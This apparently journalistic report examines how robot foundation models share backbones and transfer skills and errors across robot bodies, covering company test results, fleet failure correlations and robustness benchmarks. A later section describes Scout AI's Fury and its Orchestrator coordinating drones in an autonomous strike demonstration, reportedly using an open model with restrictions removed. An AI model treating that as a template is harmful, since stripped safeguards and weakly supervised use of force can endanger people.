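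For comparison, the team asked ten experienced operators to fold a shirt by remote control with the same UR5e pair. They averaged 375 hours of practice across the company's robots, including long experience with the small station, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each operator made three attempts without a warm-up. The shirt started flat on the table each time, and the operators had the same time limit and scoring as the network.

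| | Task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The test is too small to show that the two are equal. With 30 attempts and a success rate near 80%, chance alone could shift the result by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The human success rate also doesn't match 30 attempts, since 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. One or more attempts may have been added or dropped. Neither problem undermines the main finding that a robot folded most of its shirts despite having no recordings of folding.

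Two things helped π0.7. Operators had recorded the UR5e pair doing other work, including the backpack and food-container tasks, so the model already had examples of how these arms reach and grasp. The 80% figure also comes from a version whose prompt included images of the goal, generated by a separate network with 14 billion parameters. Without these images, π0.7 could still fold shirts and towels, but less well. Ai and colleagues think the image network helps by finding visual analogies between the two robots. For example, it can generate an image of the UR5e's gripper holding a sleeve at a plausible angle.

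In the folding recordings, operators of the small station usually tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead lowered the gripper straight down, which suits those arms better. Ai and colleagues count this as a new strategy that emerged from training. It could also have carried over from other UR5e tasks, since the model may well have learned to grasp from above by picking up bags and boxes. In either case, π0.7 took the order of the folds and the look of a folded shirt from the small station but grasped the cloth differently on the UR5e.

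Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot be sure what is new to the network. Their training data is so large that it may include a related skill under another label or as an incidental part of another task. As a precaution, they excluded data the robots had recorded by themselves during earlier tests of generalisation. Across the paper, tasks for which a robot had recordings often succeeded more than 90% of the time. New tasks, and familiar tasks on a new robot, succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

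### Gemini Robotics 2 on hands and grippers

Google DeepMind's earlier models moved only the upper half of the humanoid Apollo. The newest model, Gemini Robotics 2, which the company announced in July 2026, also makes the humanoid walk, crouch and bend. The model's product page says it can control any type of robot. Parada names two bodies for the main model, Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo, which is a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

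Humanoid Guide lists success rates from the company's charts:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a bin bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
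| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Pick and place | 74.2% |

These figures measure how well the model runs each body. They don't measure transfer, because they don't show how much of Apollo's performance came from its own recordings and how much from the Franka's. The model's results were uneven. Every gripper task succeeded about three quarters of the time or more, while four of the five tasks with SharpaWave hands, which each have five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, failed more often than they succeeded. Humanoid Guide notes that Google DeepMind itself calls work with several fingers challenging.

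The two light bulb tasks provide the most informative comparison. The network succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew the bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw it in. Both tasks use the same robot, hands and bulb, and both require the network to recognise the bulb and its socket, so recognition cannot explain the difference. To screw the bulb in, the fingers have to line up the thread and turn the bulb without forcing it, and an error of a millimetre or two can be enough to fail. Similarly, Apollo's success rate is about 30 percentage points lower when it picks things up from the floor than from a shelf. The instruction hardly changes, but reaching the floor requires a deep bend.

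Few outsiders can currently repeat these tests, because the main model is available only to early-access partners and the smaller on-device version only to selected testers. The shirt-folding and motion-transfer results likewise come from the companies that built the models, each using its own robots. RT-1-X had a broader test because the academic laboratories ran it on arms they already used.

### Robots that were not in the training data

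In all the zero-shot tests so far, the model had been trained on the robot but not on the task. Working with an unfamiliar robot is harder. In a 2026 paper, Zha, Hancock and colleagues argue that the leading VLAs rarely work on a new robot without being trained for it, even when they have already learned from many bodies. Their method, language-action pre-training (LAP), trains the network to learn movements as descriptions in ordinary language. A phrase such as "move forward" can apply to any arm, unlike a list of joint positions, which is specific to one.

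Google DeepMind's tests of its on-device models support the complaint about new robots. The Google DeepMind model card reports results on two that the models first met during fine-tuning: the SO101, a small low-cost arm, and a robot from the company Dexmate. The team varied the hours of recordings per task and measured success with the least data and the most:

| Robot | Model | Least data | Most data |
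|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device 1 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

On the SO101, the new model's starting score matched the old model's final score. Google DeepMind trained the first On-Device model only for ALOHA, while Parada describes the second as built for several bodies from the start, with motion transfer. This suggests that experience with more bodies makes it easier to learn another. But Google DeepMind also changed other parts of the model, so the comparison can't show how much the extra bodies contributed. The SO101 percentages are also consistent with as few as 15 attempts per data point, in which case the lowest nonzero score is a single success.

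The left-hand column matters more to a buyer who hopes to use a new robot right away. With little data, even the better model failed at least three times out of four. Parada says adapting the model typically takes fewer than 200 examples and a few hours. Someone has to do this for each new type of robot.

Google DeepMind advertises that the on-device model adapts to completely new robots, but the model card lists limits. The company trained the model as a base for two-armed robots and tested it mostly on ones that stand in place. The model is limited in controlling robots with many degrees of freedom and in doing tasks unlike those in its training data. Parada writes in the announcement that moving skills from one robot body to another "remains incredibly difficult".

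A model may need extra training to control a robot reliably, even if it has already been trained on that robot's body. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* used one checkpoint for both ALOHA and a pair of Franka arms on short tasks. For tasks with many steps, it kept that general checkpoint for ALOHA but trained it further for the Franka arms to raise their success rate.

### What kind of knowledge transfers

The experiments fit a rough ranking of how readily different abilities transfer between robot bodies. Understanding what an instruction means is at the top and transfers readily. Knowing how hard the fingers should press is at the bottom, with almost no evidence of transfer.

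Knowledge of meaning and objects carries over most easily. The backbone learns most of it from the web before training on any robot, so little has to transfer between bodies. Some of what RT-2-X gained from WidowX data seems to be this kind of knowledge too. Arm length does not affect whether a model can tell "on the cloth" from "near the cloth" or whether it mistakes a china mug for a paper cup.

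The order of steps also transfers well, because people and planners can write it down. Ai and colleagues demonstrated this with kitchen jobs that no robot in their data had done, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. π0.7 could not do the whole job from a single instruction, so a person talked the robot through it with short ones, such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a second network on those instructions to take over from the person, and the robot did about as well with it. They did not record any new arm movements by remote control. Another robot could use a list of steps like this, provided that its VLA can carry out each step.

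A planner's mistakes can also carry over from one robot to another, since a wrong plan for packing a suitcase is wrong for any robot that receives it. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the same planner directed ALOHA and the Franka pair on eight long tasks, including packing a suitcase and sorting rubbish. The team counted a planning failure whenever the planner made a wrong plan or sent the VLA a wrong instruction. With a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner, the team put planning failures at 25.5% and failures by the VLA to carry out a step at 13%. With Google DeepMind's specialised planner, both were 9%.

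Movement transfers in part, and mostly between arms. ALOHA hung up tools and a UR5e pair folded shirts, so more than words and pictures must have carried over. In these cases, the robots seem to have acquired knowledge of what has to happen to the object, such as the tape ending up on the hook or the sleeve going across the shirt. Much of the rest could come from the robot's own recordings, which would explain why the UR5e pair folded shirts with a grasp that was rare in the folding recordings. This is an interpretation, since nobody has traced inside π0.7 which recordings produced which part of the movement. If it is right, a shared error would be easier to recognise by its result than by the motions that led to it. For example, two robots might both leave a shirt with one sleeve sticking out after moving in quite different ways.

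The evidence for transfer is weakest for skills involving contact and balance, such as how hard to squeeze, how to line up a thread, or how far to lean before stepping. These depend on a body's weight, motors, fingertips and joints. None of the zero-shot tests shows a five-fingered hand learning fine finger work from a gripper, or a humanoid learning to keep its balance from a table-top arm. The tasks that transferred to Apollo involved pushing a door or putting a block in a drawer, which leave more room for error. An error in grip or balance is therefore less likely to spread from one robot to another than an error about what an object is.

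Training on one robot's recordings can also make a model worse at controlling another robot, without transferring any particular skill or mistake. This happened to RT-1 on Google's mobile arm, and to the plain model that Zheng and colleagues pretrained on several robots. RT-1 had too many bodies to learn and became less accurate on the mobile arm. Looking for the same error on two robots would not reveal this kind of harm.

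## Which warehouse, household and military robots share a model

Models from Physical Intelligence have run on a wheel loader in Utah, a laundry-folding robot in San Francisco and a machine that helps feed cows on a dairy farm. These robots are unlikely to run identical weights, because a new body or job usually requires fine-tuning. Outside laboratories, different kinds of robots are therefore more likely to share a base model than the same final weights.

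### Physical Intelligence and its partners

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a waiting list for an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send data to a model and get the output back. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a customer uploads recordings, fine-tunes a π model on computers the company manages, and connects the robot to the fine-tuned model over the internet. The customer then uses the robot's failures to decide what to record next.

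Actor, a company that automates heavy machinery, runs the wheel loader, which scoops up material and loads a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence calls this a real commercial deployment. *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal for the industry*, in the newsletter Understanding Robots, reports that other partners have used the models to harvest strawberries and to portion ingredients in commercial kitchens.

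The partners are at very different stages. Weave builds home robots but has put earlier versions to work in businesses. It uses π0.6 to fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, which Physical Intelligence describes as a live deployment. Ultra uses the same model to pack customers' orders in a warehouse and has published a recording of a full shift. At both companies, people still step in when the robot needs help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that the partners supplied these results themselves.

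Almond's robot, Axol, is closer to a demonstration. It has two arms and removes the rough edges from spacers that go into other Axols. Almond had a working model for this after four days with the API, which is impressively quick but is little evidence of how well the robot would work over a month.

Robot.com, best known for delivery robots on university campuses, has a larger fleet. It had placed nearly 40 of its R-noid wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). One loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York. But Robot.com and Physical Intelligence were still developing a custom model for the R-noid when the report appeared in June 2026, so the figure doesn't show how many of the robots run a π model.

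Physical Intelligence does not yet charge its partners for API access, according to the robotics writer Leo Su, cited in Understanding Robots. The API is therefore still a trial, even where a partner's customers pay for the robot's work.

Recordings from one partner can also end up in the base model. Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the pretraining of π0.6. Weave found that, on its own laundry, its robots had 42% fewer sequences of repeated missed grasps and needed 50% fewer interventions than with a version trained without the recordings. Another partner that starts from the same base model would get weights partly shaped by those recordings. This could help a robot that packs boxes, make no difference, or introduce a habit that is absent from the warehouse's own recordings.

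Most of the applications in Physical Intelligence's announcement, from Japan to Switzerland, ran on models in the cloud. Understanding Robots gives a commercial reason, which is that a hardware company could easily steal the weights if they were on its own robots. But a delay of even half a second can be dangerous when a robot is moving, and some of Physical Intelligence's partners had trouble with their network connections. Sunday Robotics, which makes a household humanoid, moved its software from cloud servers onto the robot after finding that home Wi-Fi was less reliable than its model. When a cloud service goes down, it can also stop all the robots that depend on it, even if their models were fine-tuned separately, a common-cause failure that comes from the servers rather than the weights.

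Dream Labs, a smaller supplier, comes closer to selling one checkpoint for many customers' robots. Its API requires no fine-tuning if the robot has two arms and stands in a fixed position. Customers who use it that way presumably all get the same weights, although their robots may come from different makers. For other robots, or for better performance, Dream Labs offers fine-tuning, which again gives each customer a separate copy.

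### Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Skild AI and Xiaomi

Google DeepMind has the clearest example of one checkpoint running different bodies, the Apollo 2 humanoid and the Franka Duo, but has shown it mainly in demonstrations. Only early-access partners can use the VLA so far, but according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026), the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is available through Google AI Studio. A company can therefore build a product in which Google's planner directs a robot that uses another developer's VLA or none.

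Many more robots may thus come to share the planner than the VLA, including machines as different as a warehouse arm and a hospital cart. According to Understanding Robots, Google DeepMind aims to be the "Android" of robotics, which would mean supplying the software for hardware that other companies build. For now, its robot models are available only through a waiting list that is more than a year old.

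NVIDIA, by contrast, publishes GR00T's weights for anyone to download. It has released its own adaptations, including the surgical version and the one that puts apples on a plate. When it launched GR00T N1 in March 2025, it also showed a humanoid from 1X tidying a home with a model adapted from it. These are research releases and demonstrations. Nobody who downloads the weights has to report how they use them, so there is no reliable count of the robots that run models derived from GR00T. A fault in the published model could be present in robots NVIDIA doesn't know about.

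Skild AI says its Skild Brain can control many types of robot for tasks including inspection, packaging and moving around while handling objects. The company also offers individual skills, such as grasping and navigation, through an API. MoveTheNeedle.news compares Skild AI with Physical Intelligence and with FieldAI, whose software for construction and industrial sites runs entirely on the robot. These descriptions come from the companies and don't show whether two Skild AI customers run the same checkpoint or different models built from the same base.

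The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi has tested a research model on several robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes how the company made up for the shortage of robot recordings. People used handheld grippers fitted with cameras to record more than 100,000 hours of themselves handling objects in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites. Xiaomi trained the model on these recordings first, then on more than 10,000 hours of recordings from robots with various bodies, to adapt it from the handheld gripper to robot arms.

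Xiaomi then fine-tuned the model on four difficult tasks, using an average of less than ten hours of data per task. It succeeded 75% of the time, against 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The model also packed a suitcase, which took more than ten minutes and required the robot to move around a room. Xiaomi ran these tests itself, and they are evidence that the base model is capable, but not that robots are doing real work with it. Xiaomi has promised to release the weights, which would let other companies use the model as they use GR00T.

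### Figure, Tesla and the household robot

Figure and Tesla keep their robot models for their own humanoids. Understanding Robots notes that Figure has only talked about selling its hardware and software together, so another manufacturer can't put Figure's model, Helix, in its own robot. Every robot of one type from such a company can run the same checkpoint on the same body. A flaw in that checkpoint could then appear in thousands of homes, but only in those with that brand of robot.

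The technology is not yet ready for thousands of homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's results for Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that the robots had not seen before. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The humanoids completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

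Figure ran this test itself, and the comparison is about training data rather than transfer between robots. It still shows how much of a household robot's ability can come from one large dataset. If those recordings contained a consistent mistake, such as people always leaving a towel on the heater, every robot trained on them could learn it.

There is more evidence that home robots share a model within a brand than between brands. The best evidence that different machines share a base model in daily use comes from Physical Intelligence's industrial and commercial partners. But even a company that trains its own robot model rarely starts from nothing. When Figure introduced the first Helix in February 2025, it said the slower of the model's two parts was built on an open-weight vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Figure didn't name that model, so outsiders can't tell which other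 robots had the same starting point.

### Common backbones and base models

Developers that name their starting models often build on the same few language-model families. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* confirms that π0.7 is built on Google's Gemma 3, and Google DeepMind built its on-device VLA from its on-device Gemma models. Xiaomi started from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model by the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA also trained Qwen3-VL further to make Cosmos-Reason2, the backbone of GR00T N1.7.

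| Starting point | Robot models built from it | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | π0, π0.7, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Backbones from one family, in different versions |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, GR00T N1.7 | A backbone, after extra training by NVIDIA in GR00T's case |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | OpenVLA | Not shared with the other models here |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA's surgical and apple-handling versions | A base model |
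| π models (Physical Intelligence) | Partners' fine-tuned models | A base model, if they started from the same version |

The models in the Gemma row do not all share the same backbone. π0 uses PaliGemma, which comes from an early Gemma, while π0.7 uses Gemma 3, a later network with different weights. Google DeepMind has not specified which Gemma its on-device model uses. The same developer trained all of these networks, probably on much of the same text and many of the same pictures, so they may well share some weaknesses.

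The Qwen3-VL row is a closer match, at least for some versions. The smallest of Xiaomi's three model sizes appears to start from the same 2-billion-parameter edition of Qwen3-VL that NVIDIA used. If so, a humanoid running GR00T in the United States and a Xiaomi robot in China could get their ability to interpret images from the same set of weights. Both companies trained further, on different recordings and for different bodies, so some of the original model's behaviors may have been lost.

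Qwen also influenced Xiaomi's robot model in a way that the four levels of sharing don't cover. Xiaomi had too many recordings to label by hand, 100,000 hours in all, so it used another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write captions describing how the gripper and objects moved in each short clip. If Qwen3.5-27B tends to describe a china mug as a paper cup, the robot model may learn to do the same, even though none of Qwen3.5-27B's weights were copied into it.

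Some models share only training data, the loosest of the four levels of sharing. OpenVLA was trained on nearly a million recordings from the Open X-Embodiment collection, and π0's much larger training mixture includes part of the same collection. The two models have different backbones and come from different laboratories.

A buyer can't easily tell from a finished robot which model it was built on. π0, π0.5, OpenVLA and GR00T all have downloadable weights, and a company can fine-tune one of them and sell the result under its own name. The model's backbone may have come from a third company. Two warehouses could buy robots from competing suppliers to avoid depending on one of them, and still get fine-tuned versions of the same model.

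### What Scout AI's Fury controls

Scout AI, a Californian defence company founded in 2024, uses the name Fury for two kinds of control. As a VLA, Fury can drive a vehicle directly, while the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator gives instructions to vehicles that have their own software. Press reports often treat these as one system, which makes it seem as if a single network steers a truck and flies a drone.

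Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital* reported in 2025 that Scout AI's model, Fury, ran two of the company's own prototypes, a ground vehicle called the G01 and a drone called the A01, at its proving grounds in the Santa Cruz Mountains. The company said Fury controlled them directly, issuing motor commands in real time. The report doesn't establish whether both vehicles ran the same checkpoint or two different models named Fury.

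Nominal, which sells software to Scout AI for organising test data, describes how Scout AI trains Fury. During a drive, an operator speaks into a microphone to describe the scene or record an instruction, such as a warning of steep terrain or an order to reverse into a turn. Software transcribes the words and matches them to the video and the vehicle's readings. Afterwards, reviewers criticise how the vehicle behaved, and operators add what they were thinking at the time. Scout AI then retrains Fury on the corrected recordings. A VLA for a kitchen arm learns in a similar way, but Fury also trains on examples of a soldier's or test driver's reasoning.

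Scout AI then moved Fury to vehicles it hadn't built. In August 2025 the US Army awarded agreements to Scout AI, Forterra and Overland AI to fit their self-driving software to Infantry Squad Vehicles, light open trucks for carrying soldiers. The three agreements total about $15.5 million, and soldiers were to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026, according to the Army's notice, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025). In a LinkedIn post quoted by Breaking Defense, Colonel Ken Bernier, the Army's project manager for Future Battle Platforms, called the effort an opportunity to assess how reliable commercial autonomy is. The Army had therefore paid for a trial but had not adopted Fury.

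In an announcement that ASDNews published as *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract* (2025), Scout AI describes the agreement more grandly, as a "major contract" that runs for 16 months, after which the Army may buy up to $150 million worth of units. That is almost ten times what the Army committed to all three companies together. According to the announcement, Fury drives using cameras alone, Textron Systems leads the work of fitting it to the vehicle, and Edge Case Research will independently check the safety case. Neither the Army nor Scout AI appears to have published the results of the May evaluation.

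A month after the award, Scout AI announced a second type of ground vehicle, the NOMAD, which it developed with an offshoot of the Hendrick Motorsports racing team. According to Soldier Systems' *Scout AI Partners with Hendrick Motorsports Technical Solutions on NOMAD* (2025), the NOMAD was the first vehicle to use a new, lighter and faster model that Scout AI designed for small machines. The Infantry Squad Vehicle and the NOMAD may therefore run different checkpoints. The two vehicles would still share a base model if the lighter model was derived from the earlier one, but Scout AI hasn't said whether it was.

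The Orchestrator works much more like the planners in civilian robots. Scout AI (2026) showed it in February in a film of one ground vehicle and several drones in central California. A commander typed or spoke an objective, the Orchestrator wrote a plan, and the commander approved it. The Orchestrator then gave each machine its part and changed the plan as reports came in. When one drone found the target vehicle, the Orchestrator redirected the others, and after the attack it assessed the damage.

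Scout AI's Orchestrator reads each vehicle's documentation and writes commands in the format its existing software accepts. According to Scout AI, it leaves flight controllers and driving software unmodified. A drone in such a fleet doesn't need Fury's driving network on board, just as a robot can take instructions from a Google planner without containing Gemini's weights. A mistake in the Orchestrator could still send several machines to the wrong place at once, because they all follow the same plan.

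*Swarm control*, Flaherty's report for a trade magazine, describes the Orchestrator as using a VLA to coordinate the fleet. This is confusing because the Orchestrator produces text for other software, not movements. The report otherwise closely follows Scout AI's press release, and the magazine New Atlas credits the company as the source of its article, so these articles can't independently confirm Scout AI's statement that nobody scripted the mission or drove the vehicles by hand. None of them gives a success rate or the number of earlier attempts.

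In April 2026, GovCon Wire's *Scout AI Raises $100M in Series A Funding Round to Scale Fury* reported the new funding and put the company's contracts with the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, at $11 million. It described the February film as a demonstration of an autonomous strike mission. The investment is good evidence that Scout AI can pay for larger models and more test vehicles, but not that the existing ones work.

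The current US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input also needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions, such as certain defensive systems. In Scout AI's film, the commander approves the plan at the start and an operator supervises, but the Orchestrator arranges later actions by itself. Whether such a system needs this approval depends on who selects the target, which is unclear from the company's description.

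### One model in civilian and military robots

No publicly documented case shows the same robot checkpoint running in both a civilian and a military machine. The nearest thing to a link is Scout AI's Orchestrator, which Will Knight reported in *WIRED* in February 2026 uses a large open-source model with the restrictions removed. Scout AI did not name the model. Knight also wrote that smaller models aboard the ground vehicle and the drones receive commands from the large one and direct the steering systems.

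If Knight's account is right, Scout AI's planner shares a base model with any civilian software other companies have built from it, which could include office assistants and, conceivably, a warehouse robot's planner. Knight doesn't say what the network that drives Fury's vehicles was built from. Nominal describes VLAs in general as fine-tuned vision-language models, so an open backbone is plausible for Fury too, but this is only an inference from how most developers work.

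The lack of a documented case is also weak evidence that none exists. Anyone can download the weights of π0 or GR00T, fine-tune them on recordings from a military vehicle, and never publish the result. Whether this is legal depends on the licences of the model and whatever it was built from.

Alibaba released Qwen3-VL under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits use for any purpose, including weapons. Physical Intelligence chose the same licence for π0's code, but π0's weights derive from Google's Gemma through PaliGemma, and Gemma's terms cover derived models. Those terms prohibit dangerous, illegal or malicious activities but do not mention military use. A defence ministry's lawful vehicle project would probably comply with them, although Google could disagree.

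OpenVLA is formally more restricted because it inherits the licence of Llama 2, and Meta's rules for that model forbid military and warfare uses. In November 2024, Meta announced that it would allow American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama models. A US defence contractor may therefore be permitted to use OpenVLA's weights when a contractor in a country without such an exception is not.

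Company policies have also moved towards allowing military work. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Some robot makers have kept stricter promises. In a 2022 open letter, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. But that pledge covers only their own machines, not those of a company that builds its own vehicle and downloads a model to drive it.

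Figure's published master plan rules out military uses for its humanoids. Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, sits on Figure's board, according to a company profile by OODA Loop. His position could help the companies exchange ideas about training, but there is no public evidence that Scout AI's Fury and Figure's Helix share any weights or recordings.

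## How an ordinary error spreads through a shared model

Most errors in a shared model are likely to be accidents. For example, a robot in one kitchen might throw away somebody's china mug, and the same error can then spread to robots that have never been near that kitchen.

Suppose a developer records thousands of kitchen clean-ups. In every recording the white cups on the counter are paper, and the operator puts them in the bin. The staff's mugs happen to be blue. No recording contains a white china mug, so training never penalises the network for what it would do with one.

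The trained weights then encode something like a wrong belief, so a robot running them throws away a white cup it sees near a bin. The backbone may be able to tell china from paper, but the robot recordings didn't train the rest of the network to use that distinction. The developer's tests won't reveal the problem if they use the same kitchen and mugs.

After the developer releases the checkpoint, one customer runs it unchanged on a small table-top arm. Another fine-tunes it on 200 recordings for a UR5e that clears trays in a canteen. If those recordings show white mugs going into the dishwasher, fine-tuning will probably correct the error in that copy. If they don't, little in the training will change the link between white cups and the bin, so the copy will probably keep it.

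Both robots may work well for months, until someone leaves a white mug beside the bin. Each arm reaches for it, but the result depends on the body. The small arm may grip the mug too weakly, so that it slips and rolls across the counter. The UR5e, which can carry 5 kilograms, lifts the mug and drops it into the bin, where it breaks. The difference would be even greater if the arms hit somebody's hand. At half a metre a second, an arm with 2 kilograms of moving parts has 0.25 joules of kinetic energy, and one with 15 kilograms has about 1.9 joules.

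Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that the same commanded displacement can produce different physical behaviour on two robots. A different gripper also changes how a robot recovers from an error. The owner of one arm would report a dropped mug and the owner of the other a broken one, and they might never find out that both arms had the same fault.

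### The average day and the bad day

How much a shared error matters to a whole fleet depends on how often its robots fail together. Suppose there are N robots, each of which fails on a given day with probability p. The correlation ρ between two robots is 0 if a failure of one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always fail on the same days. If X is the number of robots that fail in a day, and every pair has the same correlation, then

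E[X] = Np

Var(X) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The expected number E[X] doesn't depend on ρ, because averages add up the same way whether or not the failures are linked. The variance measures how widely the daily number varies around that average. Its first term comes from the individual robots, and its second comes from the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each of which adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). A large fleet has far more pairs than robots, so even a small correlation can account for most of the variance.

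For 1,000 robots that each fail on one day in a hundred, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Expected failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average, and is calculated as the square root of the variance. If failures were unrelated, more than 20 of the 1,000 robots would fail on fewer than one day in 500. If failures were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), all 1,000 would fail on one day in 100 and none would fail on the other 99.

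Even a correlation of 0.1 allows for some very bad days. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, it could mean that all of them fail on one day in a thousand and about nine fail on every other day. It could also mean that about 110 fail on one day in eleven and none fail on the other ten. The formula gives the same standard deviation in both cases, so an operator who wants to know how bad the worst day could be also needs to know what triggers the failures.

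Sharing a model therefore makes bad days worse without raising the average number of failures, as long as p stays the same. But sharing may well lower p, because recordings from many robots include more mugs than recordings from one kitchen. The academic laboratories that tested RT-1-X on their own arms mostly got better results from pooled data. Suppose sharing halves p from 0.01 to 0.005 and raises ρ from 0 to 0.1. The expected number of failures falls from 10 a day to 5, but the standard deviation rises from 3 to 22. At that correlation, p would have to fall about a hundredfold from 0.01 to bring the standard deviation back to 3.

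Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is when robots fail together. If each failure breaks one mug, the total damage is the same whether or not the failures coincide, so the owner should prefer the lower average failure rate. A hospital whose staff can do the work of 30 stalled delivery carts, but not 300, has reason to accept more failures in total if they happen on different days.

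The formula also works when the correlation varies between pairs, provided that ρ is the average over all pairs. Suppose the fleet has 500 arms and 500 humanoids, with a correlation of 0.1 between robots of the same type and none between the types. The average correlation is then about 0.05, and the standard deviation is 22 rather than 32. Mixing bodies would therefore give some protection, but only if different bodies running the same model fail on different occasions.

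### Whether VLAs fail alike

No published study appears to have measured ρ for one checkpoint on two different bodies. In principle, researchers could simply put both robots in the same series of scenes and count how often both fail. If each robot fails in 10% of scenes, both would fail in 1% if their failures were unrelated. If both instead fail in 5%, the correlation ρ is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44. Almost any robot would fail in some scenes, such as one with a cup wedged behind a kettle, so the researchers would also need to test two robots running unrelated models for comparison.

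The existing evidence mostly compares different models on one body. Much of it comes from LIBERO, a set of table-top tasks for a simulated arm on which many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the scenes in seven ways and tested ten models. The figures below are success rates in per cent for five of the models and five of the changes:

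| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Light changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 76.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

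The most telling comparison is between OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, which is OpenVLA-OFT after further training by reinforcement learning. Their success rates differ by less than three percentage points under each of the seven changes. The extra training slightly improved the score on the original tasks but left the model's weaknesses almost unchanged. A robot owner who fine-tunes a base model for a familiar task could get the same result. However, we can't tell from success rates alone whether the two models failed in the same scenes. If each failed in 40% of scenes for unrelated reasons, both would fail in only 16% of scenes.

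Larger changes to a model can alter its weaknesses. OpenVLA-OFT descends from OpenVLA but performs far better when the camera is moved, partly because it also has a wrist camera. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 17% of those trials. The original π0 and π0-FAST have the same backbone and differ mainly in how they output movements, but moving the camera reduced success to 16% for π0 and 66% for π0-FAST. Some of that gap may come from how each model was adapted to LIBERO, but it still suggests that robots sharing a backbone can have different weaknesses.

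The models tolerated reworded instructions partly because they were ignoring the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it usually reached for the soup anyway, and its success rate fell almost to zero. A person who saw a robot running such a model reach for the wrong object might not be able to correct it by telling it so.

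*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same behaviour in the models OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, so a model can score well by repeating memorised movements. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper when the bottle was gone, and it picked up a can of soup that had been put there instead. It also made the usual movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

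Zhou and colleagues then moved the target object by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position. The newer π0.5 failed in the same way, but at about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never did.

OpenVLA and π0 both reach for an empty spot, probably because they learned LIBERO from the same demonstrations, in which the objects hardly ever moved. Shared weights can't explain the error, since the models have different developers and backbones. A gap in a shared dataset can evidently produce the same error in unrelated networks. A buyer who installs two suppliers' models and adapts both with the same recordings could therefore give them a common fault.

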